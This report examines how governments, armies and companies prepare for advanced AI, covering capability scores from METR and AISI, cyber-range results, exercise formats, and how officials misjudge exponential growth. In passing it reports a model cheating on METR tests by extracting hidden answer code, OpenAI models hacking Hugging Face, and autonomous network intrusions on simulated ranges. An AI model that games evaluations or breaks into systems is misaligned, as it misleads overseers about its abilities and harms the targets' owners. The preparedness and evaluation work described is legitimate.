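# Preparing institutions for advanced AI: capability briefings, thresholds, simulations and exercises

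## What institutions are preparing for and the tools they use

Governments, armed forces, regulators and companies prepare for advanced AI much as they prepare for floods, epidemics and wars. Experts brief officials, committees agree in advance on when someone must act, and staff rehearse a crisis around a table or on a replica network. They are preparing for general-purpose AI models that can write software, look for security flaws and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model that uses tools to work through many steps is called an AI agent, and anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of one. This raises the question of whether officials who have heard what an AI system can do, or have played through a crisis involving one, can plan for many copies working at once.

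Planners worry about people who use AI to do harm and about AI systems that act outside human control. An Axios report of October 2026, reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), describes a case of deliberate misuse in which one hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. These insiders are mostly unnamed, and their companies want to shape the laws that would follow, so the forecast is weak evidence about timing, though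 better evidence of what the companies are planning for. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company works through a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable.

### Capability, operational scale and tempo

A plan for advanced AI needs to include a capability figure, the operational scale and the tempo. A capability figure is a measure of what an AI system can do, such as the share of test tasks it completes. Operational scale is how much work AI systems do in real use, which depends on how many copies run and how quickly and reliably they work. Tempo is how quickly events follow one another compared with how quickly an institution can notice, decide and act. A week-long attack is slow for a network team that meets every morning, but very fast for an agency that needs a month to issue an order.

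Figures published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how far apart these quantities can be. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports the headline figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The percentage gives some idea of how demanding the delegated work is, but not of its volume. Other figures in the same release indicate the volume. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time, and Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August alone, an average of more than 370 per second.

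No staff could read them all, so software checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. These are the company's own figures, but planners need figures of this kind, and nobody could have worked them out from the 26 per cent.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before stopping. In the longest sessions, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. A supervisor who checks on the agent only when it stops would therefore go nearly twice as long between checks in those sessions.

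Estimates of how much work AI could do vary widely with the assumptions behind them. The research organisation Epoch AI made one such estimate in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* It started from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 model produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, and at that rate its output would equal that of between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the models could already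 do. With an interval this wide, the median alone is of little use for a staffing plan.

### The instruments

A briefing is a presentation in which people with relevant knowledge inform decision-makers. The closest format in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US doctrine for planning emergency exercises, is the seminar, a lecture-based session with limited interaction from participants. AI company staff give briefings when they explain to Congress what their models may soon do, and according to Axios, this kind of teaching is the main focus of the companies' crisis planning.

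A threshold is a level of capability, computing power or harm at which people have agreed in advance to take a specific action. For example, a town might evacuate when a river reaches a marked height on a flood gauge. Similarly, an AI developer might promise to withhold a model once it can break into a well-defended network. Setting a threshold spares people an argument about whether to act in the middle of an emergency, provided that someone is checking whether it has been reached.

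In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis and the participants talk through what they would do. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* opens with a corporate example, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Each team explains how it would respond, without using a computer. The two-hour "Day After" sessions on advanced AI that Girven describes for RAND, a US research organisation, are a variant of this format.

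A wargame adds an opponent, and the players' decisions change what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts this feedback at the core of its definition. NATO's handbook similarly calls for player decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. Someone therefore has to decide what each move achieves, which is called adjudication. The British ministry's main example is from 1905, when Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month, real-time game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had planned on 42 ships and seven days to carry the British Army across the Channel. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, too late to save France.

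Tabletop exercises and wargames both give people practice in making decisions, and organisers and journalists mix up the names. In July 2026, members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls the event a "war game" in its headline and a "tabletop exercise" in the summary beneath it. US emergency doctrine allows a "game" to have scripted consequences. Whether the consequences are scripted matters a good deal for AI, because players in a scripted crisis face a number of attackers fixed in advance and never find out whether a slow decision would have let that number grow.

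A proper wargame can give commanders experience of making decisions or information for decisions. In his 1966 manual for the US Naval War College, which the British ministry quotes, Francis McHugh advised designers to choose between these purposes. A game that trains its players well may therefore be a poor guide to what a real AI attack would do.

In live exercises, people practise operating real or replica systems under simulated attack. *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (CCDCOE, 2026) describes the latest edition of an annual exercise, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn ran in April 2026. More than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, in 16 teams, had two days to protect a simulated country's power grids, 5G networks and other systems against about 8,000 attacks. The exercise assumes roughly two attacks per defender, but an attacker with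 thousands of agents could launch more. The physical equivalent for emergency services is the full-scale exercise, in which crews and equipment may deploy to a scene and act as if the incident were real, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*.

A red team plays the adversary to expose weaknesses. In the Locked Shields exercise, the red team attacks in real time while "blue" teams defend (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *Locked Shields 2026*, 2026). Outside exercises, AI developers ask red teams to attack a model before release. Red teaming gives defenders information about their own weak points that no briefing on the attacker would contain.

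An after-action report describes what an exercise or incident showed and what should change. US doctrine pairs it with an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions, the people responsible and a timeline. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, for example, reports on seven games about AI-fuelled unrest. Players struggled to work out who was behind a hostile campaign in time to respond, and RAND recommends that agencies build the means to do so faster. Such reports give participants a list of things to fix, and give people who didn't take part information about how an institution might behave.

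### What "prepared" can mean

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that AI that designs its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Being prepared might mean that officials hold accurate beliefs about the systems, that the institution has a written plan, that it has working capacity (people, tools and authority that function when needed), or that it gets better results in a real event than it would have otherwise. One can check beliefs by questioning the officials and a plan by reading it. Checking capacity takes a timed trial on working equipment. Checking for better results requires a comparison with what would have happened without preparation, which no one can observe directly.

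Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes knowledge of the challenges that AI may pose as "necessary but not sufficient to confront them". The Admiralty's 1905 plan specified a number of ships and a number of days, but the ships were not available. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that government agencies today have a similar problem and need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans are not enough.

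Holding an exercise is also limited evidence that an institution is prepared. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley that most people who go wrong with a tabletop exercise do so because they start without a clear aim. They end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable result. The US doctrine defines preparedness as a continuous cycle of planning, training, equipping, exercising and correcting. This definition describes what a diligent agency does all year but doesn't address how well its response would work.

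Claims that a game changed real events need the most care. The British ministry credits Grierson's game with a reworked mobilisation plan and, through that plan, with putting the British Expeditionary Force in the right place in 1914. It is plausible that the game changed the plan, since one of its architects made sure that Parliament heard the results. The claim about 1914 is harder to support, because other causes in the nine years after the game could also explain where the force was sent. The ministry also lists the Entente Cordiale with France among the game's consequences, but the two countries signed that agreement in April 1904, the year before the game.

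### From a score to a changed plan

In principle, these tools work in sequence, each using the results of the one before. In a hypothetical case, testers find that a model breaks into 30 of 100 practice networks. Officials learn the score in a briefing and see that it exceeds a threshold they had agreed on. An agency with the authority then orders hospitals to repair known security flaws within two weeks. The hospitals rehearse the order, and half of them need six weeks. The after-action report records this, and the agency changes the plan or funds more technicians.

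Everyone in this example could do their job properly and still leave the hospitals exposed. The score describes single attempts on practice networks. Unless someone at the briefing converts it into a number of attacks per day, the threshold, the order and the exercise will all be based on a lone intruder, and a hospital could pass an exercise unlike any attack it will face. The two-week deadline may also be based on what hospitals can manage or what the agency has always asked for, rather than on an estimate of how soon attacks would come. For half the hospitals, the response lead time, from noticing the change to having the repair in place, is six weeks. Whether that is fast enough depends on the tempo of attacks, which the original score did not measure.

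### Who is preparing

Military, regulatory and corporate bodies are responsible for different parts of this chain because they differ in what they are allowed to order, how fast they decide and how much they know about the technology.

Armed forces can command their own people. They decide how to respond to an attack in minutes, but take years to plan forces and make purchases. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and US aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to the diplomatic account in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026). Armed forces also rehearse on a scale that few civilian bodies can match. NATO's Steadfast Duel exercise in 2026 had about 8,000 participants. But armed forces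 depend on private companies for the most capable AI models. In June 2026, Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during a dispute with the company.

A regulator has legal power over organisations it does not run. It can demand information and set deadlines, but it usually has to consult, give reasons and wait for replies, so even a hurried decision can take weeks. Much of what it knows about a new model comes from the developer. According to Girven, the needs that kept coming up in RAND's games included credible technical verification and the ability to act quickly, both of which regulators largely lack.

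AI developers know the most about their systems and can stop them without asking anyone. OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But developers have no authority over the defences of the organisations their models might attack. Banks and hospitals control their own networks but learn what the newest models can do from briefings and the press. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees. How much this helps a bank or a regulator will depend on what those evaluators are free to share.

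## From a capability score to a planning quantity

Most planners can't test an AI model themselves, so they start from published results. Two important sources are METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which often tests models before their release. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, and AISI counts how often a model breaks into a simulated network. Converting either result into a number of incidents per month takes simple arithmetic and several inputs that the testers mostly don't publish.

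### How METR produces a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own checks. A model then attempts each task six times, with tools, and METR records how often it succeeds.

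Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to this decline. One way to write the curve is:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person T hours, and b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80 per cent.

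The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours or more, which alarmed many commentators. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50 per cent is a low bar and that the results at 80 per cent are much less dramatic. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. If 16 and 4 hours were exact, b would equal 1, and the curve would reach 95 per cent success at about 50 minutes and 99 per cent at about 10 minutes. The last two figures are only extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Still, a hospital that wants to leave an AI system unsupervised should plan with the shorter horizon at a high success rate, while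 a criminal who can retry after a failure can use the system for longer tasks at which it succeeds less often.

The hours describe how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The hours also don't describe the amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of a model could work on them in parallel.

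### Where the measure reached its ceiling

To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

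In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. That interval is so wide because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks.

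METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. A security planner also has reason to be wary of the lowest figure, because it counts finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment as failure. That behavior is close to what an attacker does, so the figure may understate the risk.

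METR extended its tests in November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the time horizon, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This claim comes from another news outlet, The Information, so a planner should check it against METR's own data.

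### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are replica networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May 2026, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported a newer result, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

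Ten attempts are too few to show that the model's chance of success had doubled. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten, and from 26 to 88 per cent for six. The failed attempts in the first test also matter for planning. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven that failed must have averaged nearly 18, and on a real network someone would have to investigate and clean up after those too.

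The Last Ones was an easier target than a well-defended company. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

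AISI then built harder ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. Its machines have automated protection, its administrators have a dedicated workstation, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest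 run.

Zero Energy addresses some of the objections to The Last Ones, but not all. No security team watched the network or responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. On the other hand, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

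Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. A planner would most like to know how large that share is, but neither AISI nor the NCSC has given a figure.

### Growth during a planning cycle

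A plan written today takes effect later, when the models will be better. If a time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its future value is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon at the time of the test, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. People disagree about the value of d.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, adding that growth might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. The change in tasks alone shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, from 109 days to 89.

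AISI measures its own time horizon for cybersecurity tasks at 80 per cent success. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and without the cap the models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a horizon.

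The table applies the formula to these estimates.

| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of November 2025 (ITPro) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | Software tasks since 2019 (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*) | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | Cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of February 2026 (ITPro) | 5.9 times | 34 times |
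| 4.2 months | Software tasks since late 2024, METR's figure as AISI cites it (Help Net Security) | 7.2 times | 53 times |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 (Faisal) | 10 times | 102 times |
| 89 days | Software tasks since 2024 (METR) | 17 times | 295 times |

The longest doubling time in the table is less than three times the shortest, but over two years that gap produces a 37-fold difference in the forecast. An agency that adopted AISI's estimate in November 2025 would have planned for roughly a threefold rise in a year. Three months later, AISI's new estimate implied a sixfold rise.

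The formula also assumes that the doubling time, d, stays constant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic modelled this index on one from Epoch AI, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. If the rule held for Anthropic's models, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about two, and the time horizon would grow 52-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. Naam distrusts such projections. He argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and that OpenAI's success on its own internal tasks improved far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

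Planners can also underestimate growth in capability by counting from the day they hear a score instead of the day of the test. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come well after that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score is four months old when officials hear it, the defences they order take a year to build, and the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon will have grown 16-fold between the test and the day the defences are ready, but officials who counted from the briefing would expect it to grow only eightfold.

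A horizon ten times as long means that a model can complete harder tasks, not that there will be ten times as many attacks.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was 3 in 10, so p is 0.3. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent. Even a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 500. Marcus's complaint that 50 per cent is a low bar therefore matters to anyone who has to rely on the model, but much less to someone defending against it.

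Attempts are often not independent, though. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, around the model's 50 per cent horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would solve 99.9 per cent of the tasks. With a third of the tasks apparently out of reach, repetition would solve only about two thirds.

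The same could be true of networks. Imagine 100 hospitals where a single attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time on average. If every hospital is equally vulnerable, ten attempts on each would break into about 97 of them. But if 30 hospitals have a flaw that the model always finds and the other 70 don't, ten attempts on each would break into 30, and a thousand more wouldn't break into any others. AISI made all ten of its attempts on the same simulated network, so we can't tell from its result which case is closer to the truth.

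The odds can also change between attempts. A defender who notices the first intrusion can fix the weakness it exploited, and an AI company can suspend the attacker's account. But if attackers pass on what they learn from an attempt, the tenth may have a better chance than the first. A planner with no evidence about whether the odds will rise or fall should work out both cases and check whether the plan works in each.

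The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt works, which is the right quantity for a single target where even one breach is unacceptable. A response team needs the expected number of breaches, which is n × p whether or not the attempts are independent. If there were ten attempts at ten different hospitals, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the team would expect about three breaches.

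### Backlog

Whether a team can cope depends on how fast cases arrive and how fast it can deal with them. When arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog is:

backlog = (arrivals per day − capacity per day) × days

The following numbers are invented. Attackers run 100 copies of a model against a country's hospitals. Each copy makes two attempts a day, and 30 per cent succeed, which produces 60 intrusions a day. A national team can handle 40 a day, so it falls behind by 20 a day and has 600 cases waiting after 30 days. A hospital that asks for help at that point will wait 15 days, even if no more cases arrive. Each row of the next table changes one thing about this example.

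| Change (all numbers invented) | Intrusions per day | Team's capacity per day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 600 |
| Attackers run 200 copies | 120 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Attackers run 50 copies | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Better defences cut the success rate to 15 per cent | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| The AI company cuts off access after five days | 60, then 0 | 40 | 0, after a peak of 100 |
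| False alarms take up half the team's time | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |

Doubling the number of copies quadruples the backlog, and halving the number eliminates it. This is because the backlog grows with the gap between arrivals and capacity, and a modest change in arrivals can double that gap or close it. The success rate is the only input here that a test like AISI's measures. It stays at 30 per cent in every row but one, while the backlog ranges from zero to 2,400.

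### The inputs that scores leave out

The number of copies is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on attackers' resources and goals. Legitimate use gives some idea of how quickly it can change. The Russian technology site iXBT reported OpenAI's internal figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 4 agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. That 60 per cent rise in one month is much faster growth than any of the doubling times above imply, and no one could have predicted it from a time horizon.

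The Zero Energy results, unusually, include the cost of an attempt. $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168 each, or about 2,300 by GPT-6 Astra at $429 each. One copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could make about 1.6 attempts a day, at 15.4 hours a run. These figures apply to one small network, and harder problems may cost disproportionately more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve the same improvement more cheaply than an AI agent. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, and the horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. If hacking follows the same pattern, AI would be most economical for cheap attacks on many weak targets.

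AISI disabled the safeguards that normally stop the OpenAI models from helping with attacks, so its results describe a model that an ordinary customer can't use. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to have comparable hacking abilities during 2027, because according to AISI they lag four to six months behind the best closed models. No company could cut off an attacker's access to an open-weight model after five days, as one does in the table.

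Defences differ between networks, so a single success rate can't describe a whole country's networks. The NCSC advises organisations to fix known flaws within hours and to monitor their networks continuously. A planner would need to know how many organisations already do this, which a test on a simulated network can't show.

Human checking can slow down both sides. At METR, the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to review suspicious runs. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks (METR, 2026). An attacker may need much less checking, because trying a stolen password shows whether it works.

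### Overreading a score and dismissing it

There are good reasons not to read a test score as performance at work. METR compares its tasks to work that a new employee or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: software scores every task, the model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes or limit resources.

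Company data suggest that the gap is large. Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80 per cent success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure is an estimate because it includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but that adjustment doesn't explain the gap. According to OpenAI figures reported by iXBT, the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring model training to 25 per cent for writing code to run models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the increase may not come from better models. An agency that relied on METR's November result and expected AI to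 complete week-long projects unattended would be badly disappointed.

But the gap may be smaller for hacking than for research. AI companies have made their fastest gains in work where software can check the answer, such as coding and maths. Much of hacking is like this, since an attacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Naam's comparison covers research tasks, which may have no agreed answer, so his figures are a poor reason for a bank to discount AISI's results.

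People who dismiss a result because it comes from a test also assume that the test was easier than reality. This was a fair criticism of The Last Ones in April, but by December two models had broken into a network with much stronger defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that this simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It still had no human defenders, which gives an organisation with a good security team some reason to think the result overstates its risk, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an organisation that has no such team and is slow to install updates.

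Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to review it. He didn't use the result to forecast how many organisations attackers would breach.

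## How briefings and warnings are received

A good estimate of incoming attacks may not lead to a good response. The people who hear it may not believe it, may believe it but misjudge how big the problem is or how soon it will arrive, or may understand all of that and still not change their plans. Psychologists have studied how people misread growth, odds and words, mostly in experiments on students and online volunteers. Surprise attacks provide some of the best evidence of how institutions respond to warnings, because later inquiries established who knew what and when.

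### Growth

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index whose values over five successive years were 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, which gives an answer of 22,026. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the error with a simple model. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extrapolate as if the factor were:

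α × e^(βb)

An accurate person has α and β both equal to 1. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example above, b is 1. If we assume for simplicity that α is 1, someone with a β of 0.2 multiplies 148 by 1.22 five times and arrives at about 400. With the graph's β of 0.04, the same calculation gives about 180.

The legal scholar Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers keep citing it. But later researchers found the same bias with other methods, so the general finding doesn't depend on that study. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used surveys that asked US households how much they would have to repay on a loan and what interest rate that implied. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved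 less, even after the researchers accounted for many other differences between them.

Expertise reduces errors in judging growth but doesn't eliminate them. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both groups underestimated growth at rates above 1 per cent a year, though experts did so less. In one task, according to figures quoted by Econlib (2009), the correct answer was growth of 239 per cent (5 per cent a year for 25 years), and about nine in ten participants guessed too low.

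The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test people who had a strong reason to care. In March 2020, *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) asked 227 Swiss university students to imagine a country with 974 infections and estimate the number 30 days later without a calculator. The study excluded students of science and mathematics. Law, medicine and architecture were the most common subjects, so some participants may go on to run hospitals or sit in parliament. The researchers told half the students the daily growth rate and the other half the doubling time.

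| Growth of the disease | True number after 30 days | Median answer, told the growth rate | Median answer, told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 per cent a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 26 per cent a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |

Doubling times worked much better, but with fast growth the median answer was still only a quarter of the true number. Yet in each group, more than 80 per cent of the students said that the other participants had probably guessed too low. Officials may therefore agree with a briefer that people underestimate exponential growth and still underestimate it themselves.

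Schonger and Sele also asked the students how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the disease from the fast rate to the slow one, and most answers were far below the correct 985,000. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), they compared each student's answer with the gap between that student's own two forecasts. Among those who saw this question first, 66 per cent of the growth-rate group and 76 per cent of the doubling-time group gave a smaller number than their own forecasts implied. Anyone arguing for a defence budget may therefore face officials who understand a growth figure but still undervalue a measure that would slow the growth.

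Better presentation can reduce the bias. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of US adults from the same month. In the first, participants underestimated the virus's recent growth by 46 per cent on average. In the second, some participants first read a three-sentence reminder that the spread was speeding up and that cases were doubling every three days, and their estimates improved. In the third, all participants knew the doubling time and forecast 15 days ahead, but half did so in five steps of three days each. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of people who forecast all 15 days at once. Both the reminder and the steps also raised support for social distancing.

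A briefing on AI could use the same method. If a hypothetical team handles 50 intrusions a month and that number doubles every four months, the briefing should tell the team that it will face 100 a month in four months, 200 in eight and 400 in a year. Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people extrapolate shrinking quantities much better than growing ones. When 35 Utrecht students saw falling series, about a quarter of them extrapolated correctly. The briefing could therefore give the time between intrusions, which would fall from 14 hours now to two hours in a year.

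Adding more historical data to a slide about exponential growth probably won't help the audience predict it, since *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) reports that longer series didn't improve people's forecasts. The scale of the graph matters more. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 participants underestimated growth most on linear graphs and came close to the right answer on logarithmic ones, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor.

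People can misjudge large numbers even when nothing is growing. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (2022), Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues found in four studies that members of the public had trouble telling millions from billions in government budgets. Participants did better when the same amounts were rescaled to thousands or less. Officials may likewise react to the billion agent decisions a month that Anthropic reported much as they would to a million. Giving the rate as "more than 370 every second" is more likely to convey the scale.

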